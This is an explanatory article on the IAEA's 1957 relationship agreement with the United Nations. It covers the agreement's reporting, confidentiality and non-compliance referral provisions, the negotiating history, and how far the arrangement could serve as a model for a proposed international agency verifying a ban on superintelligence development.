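# The IAEA's relationship agreement with the United Nations as a template for an AI halt agency

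## The IAEA, the United Nations and the idea of an AI halt agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization based in Vienna. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has its own founding treaty, members and budget. A separate treaty, in force since 14 November 1957, ties it to the United Nations. Under that treaty, the IAEA remains autonomous but reports to the UN General Assembly every year, and to both the Assembly and the UN Security Council when a state breaks its nuclear commitments.

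Some researchers propose an international body that would stop anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They borrow several of their inspection methods from the IAEA. Whether the body should also copy the IAEA's relationship with the UN depends on what that relationship does, how it has performed since 1957 and what the alternatives are.

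### What the IAEA does and who runs it

Article II of the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute of October 1956, gives the agency two tasks. The first is to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world". The second is to ensure, so far as it can, that the help it gives does not further any military purpose. The second task led to the safeguards system, under which the agency uses accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

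IAEA safeguards, which include inspections, require a formal agreement between the agency and the state, separate from membership, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. The page counts 179 member states. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Most of these agreements follow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states do not have to do this. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items.

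A state keeps records of where its nuclear material is, and inspectors visit to compare those records with the physical stock and check the cameras and other instruments the agency has installed. Most visits are routine, but the agency can also carry out special inspections in unusual circumstances. Many states have also accepted a voluntary supplement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and helps them look for sites that a state has not declared. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

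Three organs run the agency.

- The **General Conference** consists of all member states, each with one vote, and meets once a year. It approves the budget, elects most of the Board of Governors and must approve any agreement with the UN.
- The **Board of Governors** is the executive body, and it decides whether a state has broken its safeguards obligations. It has 35 members, up from 23 in the agency's early years, as Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, recounts. The outgoing Board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms. The IAEA (2025) reported eleven such elections in September 2025.
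- The **Director General** heads the staff for a four-year term and answers to the Board. Rafael Grossi has held the post since December 2019. Neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from any government, and they may not disclose industrial secrets that they learn on the job.

The Board takes most decisions by a simple majority of those present and voting, but budget decisions need two thirds. No state has a veto, so a powerful member can be outvoted on whether it or another country has complied.

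Under the Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The report to the two UN organs is a referral. The Statute makes reporting mandatory ("shall report"), but only for non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred", and NTI describes referral as the Board's decision. The inspectors' technical finding therefore has to go through a political body before it reaches the UN.

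Iran's case in June 2025 shows the early part of this sequence. According to UN News' *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy*, Grossi told the Board that man-made uranium particles had turned up at three undeclared sites and that Iran had given no technically credible explanation after years of consultations. He also said the agency could not assure anyone that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful.

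### The UN organs that would receive a report

The United Nations has 193 member states and six principal organs. Three of these organs, the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, are relevant to an inspection agency.

Every UN member has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly. Under the Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost anything and make recommendations, but on questions of peace and security it cannot order a state to do anything. It must refer any such question that requires action to the Security Council. While the Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly may not make recommendations about it unless the Council asks. An annual report to the Assembly therefore gives an agency publicity and a hearing before every member government, but no means of enforcement.

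The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected to two-year terms. All UN members have agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The strongest of these decisions fall under Chapter VII, which gives the Council powers that no other UN organ has in comparable form. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications, and may authorize military action if those would be inadequate.

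A substantive Security Council decision needs nine votes and no veto, which is a negative vote from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain and let it pass, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council seeks a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but it has no such rule for Chapter VII, so a permanent member may veto sanctions against itself.

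Permanent members have used the veto often, though unevenly. *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, counts 162 resolutions that Russia or the Soviet Union had blocked by August 2026, and 95 vetoes by the United States. France and the United Kingdom have cast none since 1989. The backgrounder describes the Council as paralysed over the recent wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. It also lists fifteen current sanctions regimes, so the Council still acts when its permanent members agree or at least do not object.

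The Economic and Social Council commissions studies and makes recommendations on economic, social, health and related matters, and it coordinates the work of the specialized agencies. The General Assembly elects its 54 members for three-year terms. The Council may pass information to the Security Council, but it has no enforcement powers of its own.

### Specialized agencies and relationship agreements

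A specialized agency is an intergovernmental organization linked to the UN by an agreement under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. The World Health Organization, the International Labour Organization and the International Monetary Fund are examples. Each has its own founding treaty and governing body. The Economic and Social Council negotiates the agreement, and the General Assembly approves it. The Council may seek regular reports from the agency and make recommendations to it. The Assembly also examines the agencies' administrative budgets but can only recommend changes.

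The IAEA is a "related organization" of the UN, not a specialized agency. UNCITRAL's *Establishment of the Advisory Centre within the United Nations System*, a paper from the UN's commission on trade law about where to place a new body, puts it in this class with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the International Criminal Court. Related organizations have an agreement with the UN outside Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter, and they need not work in the economic and social fields that Article 57 covers. Press reports blur this legal distinction when they call the IAEA "the UN nuclear watchdog", as they commonly do. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) is one example.

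The IAEA has a relationship agreement with the United Nations, a type of treaty that sets out how the UN and another international organization report to, consult and assist each other. According to UNCITRAL, such agreements usually cover attendance at each other's meetings, exchange of documents, reports to the General Assembly or notifications to the Security Council, and shared arrangements for staff and services. Specialized agencies have them too, so the term alone doesn't indicate much about how closely an organization is tied to the UN. The IAEA's agreement, reproduced in its *The Texts of the Agency’s Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), recognizes the agency as an "autonomous international organization" working "under the aegis of the United Nations".

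A new organization could also be tied more closely to the United Nations, as a subsidiary organ created by the General Assembly or the Security Council. A subsidiary organ has no founding treaty of its own, and its mandate comes from the organ that created it.

### What a halt agency would do

A halt agency, as the term is used here, is a proposed international body that would verify and help enforce a ban on developing superintelligence. No such agency exists. Much of the detailed drafting comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit whose researchers argue that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. The short definition of superintelligence given above comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the text of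 MIRI's proposal for a coalition.

A treaty needs terms that inspectors can apply. *Article II* of the draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers any AI whose cognitive abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that directly, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. The drafters call the text illustrative and write in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that they are "not well-versed in international law".

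The inspectors' work would broadly resemble IAEA safeguards, with computer chips instead of uranium. Advanced AI systems acquire their abilities through training, an automated process of adjustment that uses thousands of specialized chips. The chips are expensive, and few companies can make them. MIRI's *Summary* of the coalition proposal notes that Nvidia designs most of them, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and that TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. An agency could therefore track chips from the factory onward and have states gather large clusters into monitored facilities, where it would verify that no training run exceeds an agreed amount of computation. It would also inspect suspected sites at short notice, and a governing body would decide whether a violation had occurred.

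The resemblance is limited because better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same number of chips, whereas plutonium does not become easier to make into a bomb each year. The agency would therefore have to revise its thresholds as the field advanced, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict some kinds of research.

### Why the tie to the UN matters, and where opinions part

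An inspectorate can find a breach without being able to stop it. The IAEA's Statute lets it cut off assistance, call for the return of material and equipment it has supplied, and suspend a state's rights of membership. These penalties hurt a government that wants the agency's help but have little effect on one that has decided to build a weapon without it. A halt agency that only imposed restrictions would have even less to withdraw. It would need to report breaches to a body that can act on them, and under the Charter the obvious choice is the Security Council.

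States could link a halt agency to the UN in broadly three ways. They could copy the IAEA's 1957 arrangement, giving the agency its own treaty and governing board, a yearly report to the General Assembly and a duty to refer violations to the Security Council. Or they could tie it more closely to a UN organ, either as a specialized agency or as a subsidiary of the Assembly or the Security Council. Specialized-agency status seems a poor fit, because the Economic and Social Council, which would coordinate the agency, has no authority over threats to peace.

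The remaining option is to build the agency outside the UN. In the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would lead an executive council that oversees the inspectors. Member states would themselves impose sanctions on violators or, as a last resort, disrupt their facilities. MIRI lists appealing to the Security Council as one of the steps members could take.

One disagreement among supporters of these designs is over whether referral to the Security Council leads to action. The Council can bind every UN member, which no coalition can do, but it may do nothing about a case referred to it.

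They also disagree about whether a referral could work against the permanent members, and whether it could work quickly enough. The United States and China lead the world in AI and both hold a veto, so the states that a halt most needs to restrain can block its enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which leaves little time for long diplomatic exchanges over a suspected violation.

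The remaining dispute is whether autonomy protects an agency's independence and the secrets it holds. A separate board and staff may shield technical findings from Security Council politics, but the board consists of governments with their own interests. Inspectors of AI facilities would handle code, training data and details of chip use that companies and governments guard closely, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a risk of their own proposal. States are unlikely to open such facilities unless they trust the agency to keep what it learns confidential, but the agency would have to disclose enough to persuade other governments that a violation had occurred.

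## What the 1957 agreement says and how it works

The relationship agreement between the IAEA and the United Nations has 24 articles. About ten deal with housekeeping such as pensions, statistics and travel documents, and the rest set out the two organizations' obligations to each other. Article XVI of the IAEA's Statute lets the Board of Governors conclude an agreement with the UN, subject to the General Conference's approval, and requires it to contain only two provisions. The first is that the agency must send reports to UN organs. The second is that it must consider the resolutions those organs adopt about it and, when they ask, report on what it did as a result.

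A preparatory commission of 18 states negotiated the text for the IAEA, and an advisory committee under UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld negotiated it for the UN. Individual governments did not have to ratify the agreement. It entered into force once the IAEA's General Conference and the UN General Assembly had both approved it, on 23 October and 14 November 1957 respectively.

### Autonomy under the UN's aegis

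In Article I of the IAEA's agreement, the UN recognizes the IAEA as the agency responsible for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, "under the aegis of the United Nations as specified in this Agreement". "Aegis" has no fixed legal meaning, but the words "as specified in this Agreement" mean the UN can ask of the agency only what the other articles provide. In the next paragraph, the UN recognizes the IAEA as autonomous because of its intergovernmental character and international responsibilities. In return, the IAEA recognizes the UN's responsibility for peace and security and for economic and social development, and the UN keeps whatever rights the Charter gives it in the atomic field.

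An earlier draft called the IAEA "primarily responsible" for this work. The two sides deleted "primarily" in June 1957, which left it unclear whether the agency was the only responsible body or one of several. They then exchanged letters recording that the agency "will have the leading position in this field".

Article I also requires the agency to act in conformity with UN policies that further "safeguarded world-wide disarmament". The Statute contains the same duty in nearly the same words. On paper, this obliges the agency to follow those policies, whereas elsewhere it only has to take note of UN policies. But the clause covers only disarmament, and it names no organ that could rule on whether the agency has conformed.

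### Reports and resolutions

Article III.1 requires the IAEA to report on its activities to the General Assembly at every regular session. The IAEA must also report to the Security Council "when appropriate" and notify it whenever the agency's work raises a question within the Council's competence. It must report to the Economic and Social Council and other UN organs on matters that concern them, with no fixed schedule.

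The Board drafts these reports, and the General Conference approves them or sends them back with recommendations. The member states as a whole therefore control what the agency tells the UN about its ordinary work. The Conference used this power even before the agreement entered into force. Its resolution, published as the IAEA's *Report to the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1957), authorized the Board to prepare and submit a first report as soon as possible after the agreement took effect.

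Under Article V, the IAEA "shall consider" any resolution about it that the General Assembly or one of the UN's councils adopts. The agency does not have to do what the resolution recommends, but it must report, if the UN asks, on any action that it or its members have taken as a result. Any action must accord with the agency's Statute, so a resolution cannot give the agency powers that its members have not given it.

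For example, on 31 July 1958 the Economic and Social Council adopted a resolution expressing the hope that the IAEA would send it a yearly report to help it coordinate the UN's economic and social work. The Secretary-General's office forwarded the text in August, and the Board discussed it in September. The Director General then explained the legal position to the General Conference in an IAEA note, *Arrangements for a Possible Report to the Economic and Social Council* (1958).

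Article V required the agency to consider the request, and Article III required it to report on matters within the Council's competence, but neither article required annual reports. The General Conference could authorize them. According to the note, the resolution "does not in itself place a legal obligation on the Agency to report annually".

In the note, the Director General did not oppose a yearly report to the Council, and asked only that it complement the one to the General Assembly without duplicating it. The IAEA was about to join a UN technical assistance programme, which would give it more business with the Council and probably enough news for a report each year. The UN body had made a polite request, and the agency considered it on its merits and left the decision to its own members.

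### Attendance, agendas, legal opinions and the budget

Article VII lets the head of each organization attend the other's meetings, but on unequal terms. The UN Secretary-General may attend the IAEA's General Conference and Board and take part, without a vote, on matters of common interest. The IAEA's Director General may attend the General Assembly's plenary meetings for consultation, and may take part without a vote in its committees and in the Economic and Social Council. Directors General may attend Security Council meetings only if the Council invites them.

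Article VIII lets the UN and the IAEA propose agenda items to each other. The IAEA's Director General must include UN proposals in the provisional agenda of the General Conference, the Board or another suitable organ, and the UN Secretary-General must bring IAEA proposals to the attention of the appropriate UN organ. Neither procedure requires the receiving body to make a decision.

Under Article X, the UN agreed to let the IAEA's General Conference and Board ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions, which are authoritative but not binding, on legal questions arising from the agency's work. The General Assembly gave this permission on the day it approved the agreement, in *Resolutions Adopted Without Reference to a Committee* (1957). The permission excludes questions about the relationship between the IAEA and the UN or its specialized agencies, so the IAEA could not ask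 the Court about a disagreement with the UN over how broadly to read "autonomous" or "consider".

The UN has little influence over the IAEA's finances. Under Article XVI, the IAEA sends its annual budget to the UN, and the General Assembly may make recommendations on the "administrative aspects", but the agency's own Board and General Conference make the decision. The Statute counts the cost of safeguards as an administrative expense, so the Assembly could arguably comment on inspection spending too. Member states pay according to a scale that follows the UN's principles for sharing costs.

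Article XX requires the IAEA to inform the UN, but not to obtain its consent, before concluding a formal agreement with another intergovernmental organization. Article XXIII allows amendments only if both sides agree and both the General Conference and the General Assembly approve. A majority in the Assembly therefore cannot increase the UN's control over the agency by resolution alone, and the agency cannot drop a duty on its own. The agreement has no termination clause.

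### Confidential information and the Security Council's right to ask for it

The two secretariats are supposed to exchange information and documents as fully and promptly as they can, but Article II allows either organization to withhold information if, "in its judgement", sharing it would betray the confidence of a member or of anyone else who supplied it. The General Assembly has no means under the agreement of overruling the IAEA's judgement.

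Article II lets the agency withhold information that a state gave it in confidence, but only "subject to the provisions of Article IX". Under Article IX the agency "shall co-operate with the Security Council" by providing, at the Council's request, the information and assistance the Council needs to maintain or restore international peace and security. If the Council asks on that ground, the agency has to hand over even confidential information.

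Only the Security Council can use the exception, and it has to make a request. The text does not specify who decides what information the Council needs, but the Council is the likely judge because the Charter gives it the responsibility that Article IX mentions. The agreement does not require the Council to keep the information secret. Article II recognizes only that the UN, like the agency, may find it necessary to restrict access to confidential material. The drafters were more cautious about the International Court of Justice. Under Article X, the agency gives the Court information subject to the agency's own arrangements for protecting secrets.

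The IAEA's promises of confidentiality to individual states may conflict with Article IX. Its standard safeguards agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons follows a model text, INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 5 forbids the agency to pass on safeguards information to "any State, organization or person". It exempts the Board and staff who need the information, but not the Security Council. A state could object that a disclosure under Article IX would break this promise, and the Council could reply that the agency had accepted Article IX long before making it. Neither text settles which obligation takes priority, and the question would matter even more for an agency holding AI companies' secrets.

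### How a referral works

Article III.2 of the 1957 agreement obliges the IAEA to inform both the Security Council and the General Assembly whenever a state is in non-compliance, as Article XII.C of the Statute uses the term. The agency already owed this duty to its own members under the Statute, and the agreement makes it a duty to the UN as well. The procedure in Article XII.C determines when the duty arises.

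Reporting begins with the inspectors, who report to the Director General. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) describes several levels in between in practice. An inspector who finds something odd first tries to resolve it on the spot with the plant operator or a national official. If that fails, the matter goes up through the section and division heads to the deputy director general for safeguards, a post the Statute does not mention. The deputy decides whether the case is credible enough to go further.

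When inspectors first compared North Korea's declarations with their own measurements, they found a difference of 60 grams of nuclear material, below the agency's 100-gram threshold for a formal "discrepancy". The inspector Olli Heinonen thought the Director General should know anyway, because North Korea had been evasive and probably had more undeclared material. After considerable debate, the safeguards staff informed the Director General.

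The Statute requires the Director General to "thereupon transmit the report" to the Board. Findlay thinks it was never realistic to expect the Director General simply to pass reports on. A Director General who hears of a possible breach may call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or travel to the capital, and this resolves many problems. These contacts let a state correct an honest mistake without public embarrassment, but they also give a state more time to conceal anything it is hiding.

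If the case goes to the Board, safeguards experts usually brief the members on the technical details before the Director General presents the findings. Since 2003 the staff have generally avoided the word "non-compliance" in their reports, setting out the facts and leaving the Board to decide whether they amount to non-compliance.

The Board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority, though it prefers consensus and often asks for further inspections and reports before it votes. In difficult cases it may request a new report for each of its regular meetings in March, June, September and December. The Statute does not define non-compliance or set a deadline for the decision.

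Once the Board has made a finding, it must call on the state to remedy the breach and must report the case to the IAEA's members and the two UN organs. The Statute does not require the Board to give the state time to comply before reporting. Unlike the agency's other reports to the UN, this one does not need approval from the General Conference, so the Board can refer a case without a vote of the full membership.

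If the state does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the IAEA may impose its own penalties. The Board can, on its own authority, cut off assistance, including assistance from other members, and ask for materials back. It can only recommend suspending a state's membership rights. The General Conference must approve the suspension by a two-thirds majority, and the state must have "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it. Findlay explains that the Board has tended not to use these penalties because a state might respond by leaving the agency, and perhaps the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards agreement too.

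The IAEA can also go to the Security Council without a finding of non-compliance. Article III.B.4 of the Statute requires it to notify the Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence, and Article III.1 of the 1957 agreement repeats this duty. According to Findlay, this route would suit cases where the agency had strong suspicions but no firm evidence, or where a state was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build a bomb. The Statute also allows the agency to take its own measures at the same time.

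The IAEA keeps inspecting after its Board refers a case to the Security Council. The agency's lawyers dislike the word "referral" because it suggests that the Board hands the case over, when in fact the Board reports it. If the Council takes up the matter, it usually asks the agency for more inspections and reports.

### The discretion in paragraph 19

The Statute's wording ("shall report") seems to leave the Board no choice once it has found non-compliance. The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, is less strict. Under paragraph 19, the Board "may make the reports" provided for in Article XII.C if it finds the agency "not able to verify" that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The Board must first consider how much assurance the safeguards have given and allow the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance.

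Paragraph 19 lowers the standard of proof. Inspectors are unlikely to find a bomb, and a government that wants to conceal one can keep them away from the evidence. The Board only has to find that the agency cannot verify that no material was diverted, not that the state diverted any. The state's refusal to cooperate may be the reason the agency cannot verify this. Not every unanswered question counts against the state, however. Carlson (2022) argues in *IAEA safeguards* that the Board should apply the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding, and seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

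Lawyers disagree about the word "may". In November 2003, while the Board was dealing with Iran's nuclear programme, the IAEA's legal counsel concluded that the Board had discretion over whether to report non-compliance to the Security Council. Findlay also reports a supporting argument from Laura Rockwood, a former legal adviser to the agency, that the Statute's safeguards provisions do not take effect by themselves and that the agency's rights against a state come from its agreement with that state. Some parties to such agreements, including Taiwan, are not IAEA members, so the power to report them cannot come from the Statute.

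Carlson reads "may" differently, as permission for the Board to report when it has strong suspicions but no proof, not as permission to keep silent after finding non-compliance. He relies on a history of the negotiations, which says paragraph 19 was meant to let the Board use its statutory powers "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". American participants wrote the history for their own government in 1984, so it is not neutral. But participants and experts from other states reviewed it, and the official records are not available.

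Carlson's reading fits the texts better. In paragraph 19, "may" applies to a case the agency cannot verify, whereas the Statute's "shall" applies to non-compliance the Board has found. Article III.2 of the 1957 agreement also supports him, because it obliges the IAEA to report any non-compliance to the UN. The agency could hardly release itself from that obligation through a separate agreement with the state under inspection. Rockwood's point about Taiwan concerns the agency's rights against a state, not its duty to the UN.

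The two readings differ less in practice than in law, because under either one the Board decides whether to find a state in non-compliance. A Board that doesn't want to refer a state can instead describe its conduct as a "failure" or a "matter of concern", as it did with South Korea and Egypt. It can also delay the report to the Council, as it did after finding Iran in non-compliance. Such a delay is easy to justify if reporting is discretionary and much harder if it is a duty. Findlay adds that the Board can report a case to the Council "for information purposes only", a milder option that appears in none of the legal texts.

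Some of the Board's powers do not depend on this dispute. Under paragraph 18, it can call on a state to take an urgent step, such as opening a site, before it reaches any conclusion about diversion. Paragraph 22 of the IAEA's model text lets a state take most disputes about its safeguards agreement to arbitration, but not a finding under paragraph 19, so no tribunal can delay a referral by reviewing the Board's judgement under that procedure.

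### How the arrangement differs from a specialized agency's

The IAEA's ties to the UN resemble a specialized agency's in many practical details, such as pensions, common staff rules and the exchange of documents. They differ mainly in which UN organ the organization deals with.

| | Specialized agency | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the tie | Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter | Article XVI of the IAEA Statute |
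| Who negotiates for the UN | Economic and Social Council | An advisory committee under the Secretary-General |
| Annual report | To the Economic and Social Council | To the General Assembly |
| Coordination | The Economic and Social Council consults the agency and makes recommendations to it | The IAEA cooperates in UN coordination measures and considers resolutions about its work |
| Administrative budget | The General Assembly may make recommendations | The General Assembly may make recommendations |
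| Breach of safeguards by a state | Outside the usual remit | The IAEA must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly |

Like the IAEA, the specialized agencies do not take orders from the UN. The 1958 resolution that asked the IAEA for an annual report also stated that the specialized agencies would go on determining their own programmes and budgets. A committee report annexed to it described coordination as working "not by directives or orders, but by consultation and persuasion". For a body that inspects states, the main advantage of the IAEA's arrangement is that it can report directly to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

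### The limits of the agreement

The 1957 agreement requires the IAEA to report to the Security Council, but no clause obliges the Council to meet when a referral arrives, put the case on its agenda, or reply. The Council can ignore the report, issue a statement, pass a resolution asking the state to cooperate, or use its powers under Chapter VII, depending on what its members want at the time. Better drafting would not have solved this, because the Council's powers and voting rules come from the Charter, and an agreement between the UN and another organization cannot change them.

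The agreement doesn't put the IAEA under the Council's command either. The Council can request information and assistance under Article IX, but no clause lets it appoint or dismiss the Director General, direct the Board's votes or overturn a finding. Its binding decisions apply to UN member states, and the IAEA is not a state. Those decisions can still affect the agency indirectly, because Article 48 of the Charter requires UN members to carry them out through the international agencies they belong to.

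The Council has also bypassed the Board more directly. After the 1991 Gulf War, it ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and entrusted the inspections to the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, rather than to the IAEA itself. According to Findlay, the Council hoped this would keep the Board, of which Iraq was then a member, from interfering in decisions on the case. The Statute places the Director General under the Board's authority and control, and the 1957 agreement has no rule for cases where the Council and the Board make conflicting demands of that official.

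## The three positions in the negotiations of 1954 to 1957

Western governments, the Soviet Union and the developing countries each wanted a different tie between the IAEA and the UN, and their bargain shaped the reporting lines in the 1957 agreement. President Dwight Eisenhower prompted the negotiations with a speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed an agency that would collect uranium and fissile material from the nuclear powers and distribute it for peaceful use. The agency would work "under the aegis of the United Nations", but he did not say which UN organ, if any, would supervise it.

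David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) gives the clearest account of who wanted what. Fischer helped negotiate the Statute, served on the Preparatory Commission and then worked for the agency until 1981. He knew the people and the arguments, but he wrote forty years later and from the agency's point of view, and the IAEA published his book. Papers from the 1950s support most of what he says about the three positions, but complicate his account of the Soviet one.

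### The eight- and twelve-nation groups

The United States first negotiated only with the Soviet Union. In an outline of 19 March 1954, it proposed that the agency report to the Security Council and the General Assembly whenever either asked, according to *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956). The U.S. State Department prepared this internal account for that year's conference on the Statute. The Soviet Union replied that the powers should first renounce nuclear weapons. By the summer of 1954, the United States had decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union.

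In early 1955 the United States began drafting a Statute with the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The last four were included because they produced uranium. American officials recognized that the group would cause trouble at the UN, since it had no Latin American member and only Australia and South Africa to represent Asia and Africa. They kept it small anyway, partly because eight governments already seemed like a lot for drafting.

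The eight sent their draft in August 1955 to all 84 states that belonged to the UN or one of its specialized agencies. The Soviet Union had agreed in July to join the talks, and in the Assembly that autumn many governments complained that they had too little say. The group then added the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India. The twelve worked out a new draft in Washington between 27 February and 18 April 1956, and a conference of 82 states began considering it in New York in September. Amendments there needed a two-thirds majority, and the twelve-nation text changed little.

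### The Western case for autonomy

Western governments wanted the agency to have as much autonomy as possible. Fischer names the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Belgium, Portugal, Australia, South Africa and, less firmly, Canada. These eight countries made up the first drafting group. The General Assembly was then spending much of its time on campaigns against colonial rule and South Africa's racial policies. Five of the eight, South Africa and four colonial powers, did not want those disputes raised in an agency that handled uranium and reactors.

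Western governments also feared that developing countries would use their voting strength in the agency's General Conference to expand technical aid beyond what the donors wanted to pay for. The first draft therefore gave most authority to a 16-member board on which the suppliers of nuclear material and know-how held ten seats. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American side in the negotiations, explain in *Atoms for Peace* that a few states would provide nearly all the contributions and expected to run the agency accordingly.

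### The Soviet case for the Security Council

In its notes to Washington, the Soviet government argued that peaceful and military uses of atomic energy were closely connected, so an agency that handled dangerous material was a matter for the Security Council, the UN organ responsible for peace. In September 1954 it asked that no state or group of states hold a privileged position in the agency, that the agency never use its powers in ways that harmed a member's security, and that the Security Council consider any question affecting the security of member states.

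According to Fischer, the Soviet Union would have preferred an agency directly responsible to the Security Council because the West would dominate the agency, and Moscow wanted to be able to use its veto if the West turned that dominance against it.

In the notes, as the State Department summarizes them, Moscow did not go quite that far. It asked for reports to the Assembly as well as the Council, and it did not mention the veto. But other Soviet demands fit Fischer's explanation. In October 1955 Moscow proposed that the Council's permanent members also be permanent members of the Board, and that financial decisions require a three-quarters majority. A government that expected to win votes would have had little use for the three-quarters rule. The Soviet delegation pressed for the rule again at the 1956 conference and lost.

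Moscow also had positive reasons to join. According to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the Soviet government expected membership to bring political influence and scientific collaboration, and it did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear work around the world. Close ties to the UN served that aim, because the Soviet Union could look for support there among developing countries.

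### The case for the General Assembly

Developing countries wanted an agency close to the UN and responsible to the General Assembly, where each of them had a vote. Burma's delegate complained in 1954 that nobody had asked Asia or Latin America to help organize the agency. In 1955 Indonesia's delegate warned against repeating the industrial revolution's division between "haves" and "have-nots", and asked for a governing body that represented Asia, Africa and Latin America fairly.

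At the Washington talks, India and Brazil could press this case as members of the drafting group. Fischer says the developing countries tried to make the IAEA more like a specialized agency. In most specialized agencies, the conference of all members makes the final decisions and can rewrite the budget. He describes the change of the chief executive's title from "General Manager" to "Director General" as one symbol of this effort. At the New York conference, the developing countries won the General Conference a right to discuss any matter within the Statute and a say in appointing the Director General, but the Board kept most of its powers.

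UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld also favoured a close tie. According to Fischer, people thought he considered even peaceful atomic energy too important to leave to an autonomous body. His actions fit that reputation. In October 1955, before the agency had a Statute, he set up a subcommittee of the UN system's coordinating body to watch over the agency's future work. In March 1956, at the Assembly's request, he established a scientific committee on the effects of radiation, which put that subject under the UN instead of the new agency.

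### How the Statute divided the reports

The twelve-nation group made the General Assembly, rather than the Economic and Social Council, the principal recipient of the agency's reports because it expected the agency's work to be political as well as economic. This gave the developing countries a yearly discussion in the organ where they were strongest. The Western states could accept this because the Assembly's resolutions were only recommendations, which the agency had to consider but did not have to follow.

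Fischer credits the Soviet Union with the clause that requires the agency to notify the Security Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence. The Americans had already offered reports to the Council on request in March 1954, but the clause required the agency to notify the Council even without a request. Fischer points out that this let the Soviet Union use its veto if its interests required, which the American Baruch Plan of 1946 had sought to prevent.

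The Soviet Union did not get control of the agency itself. It had one vote among 23 on the Board, which would decide whether a state had broken its obligations. Western governments kept the veto from applying to that decision, but they left the Soviet Union able to veto action by the Security Council in response to a breach.

### The American proposal for a specialized agency

The Soviet Union and the United States also disagreed over whether the IAEA should be a specialized agency. In November 1954 the Soviet government complained that the United States was sponsoring a General Assembly resolution to give it that status, which would make it answerable to neither the Assembly nor the Security Council. It pointed out that Washington had earlier agreed that the agency would report to the Assembly and, where appropriate, to the Security Council. The resolution the Assembly adopted left the issue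 open, suggesting only that the agency negotiate "an appropriate form of agreement" with the UN.

A year later the Assembly asked Hammarskjöld to study the relationship with the help of his advisory committee of seven governments. On 26 March 1956, while the twelve nations were still meeting in Washington, the US delegation gave the committee a list of ten principles, which the United Nations (1956) circulated as a restricted paper. The first was that the UN should recognize the IAEA as "the specialized agency" responsible for carrying out its Statute, and that the IAEA should function as "an autonomous international organization".

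The Americans' list included reports to both the General Assembly and the Security Council, contrary to Moscow's charge that they proposed to avoid the political organs. The delegation conceded that the relationship had "certain unusual features". The specialized-agency model probably appealed to Washington because it came with a well-understood form of independence.

Hammarskjöld's *Study of the question of the relationship* (1956) went to the committee on 2 April. The version that the Assembly published on 20 April, which Bechhoefer and Stein quote, follows the American sentence closely but replaces the disputed label "specialized" with Eisenhower's phrase, calling the IAEA "the agency, under the aegis of the United Nations". The United States still got most of the substance it wanted, because its wording on autonomy survived almost unchanged into the 1957 agreement, as did the provisions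 on reports and the duty to consider resolutions.

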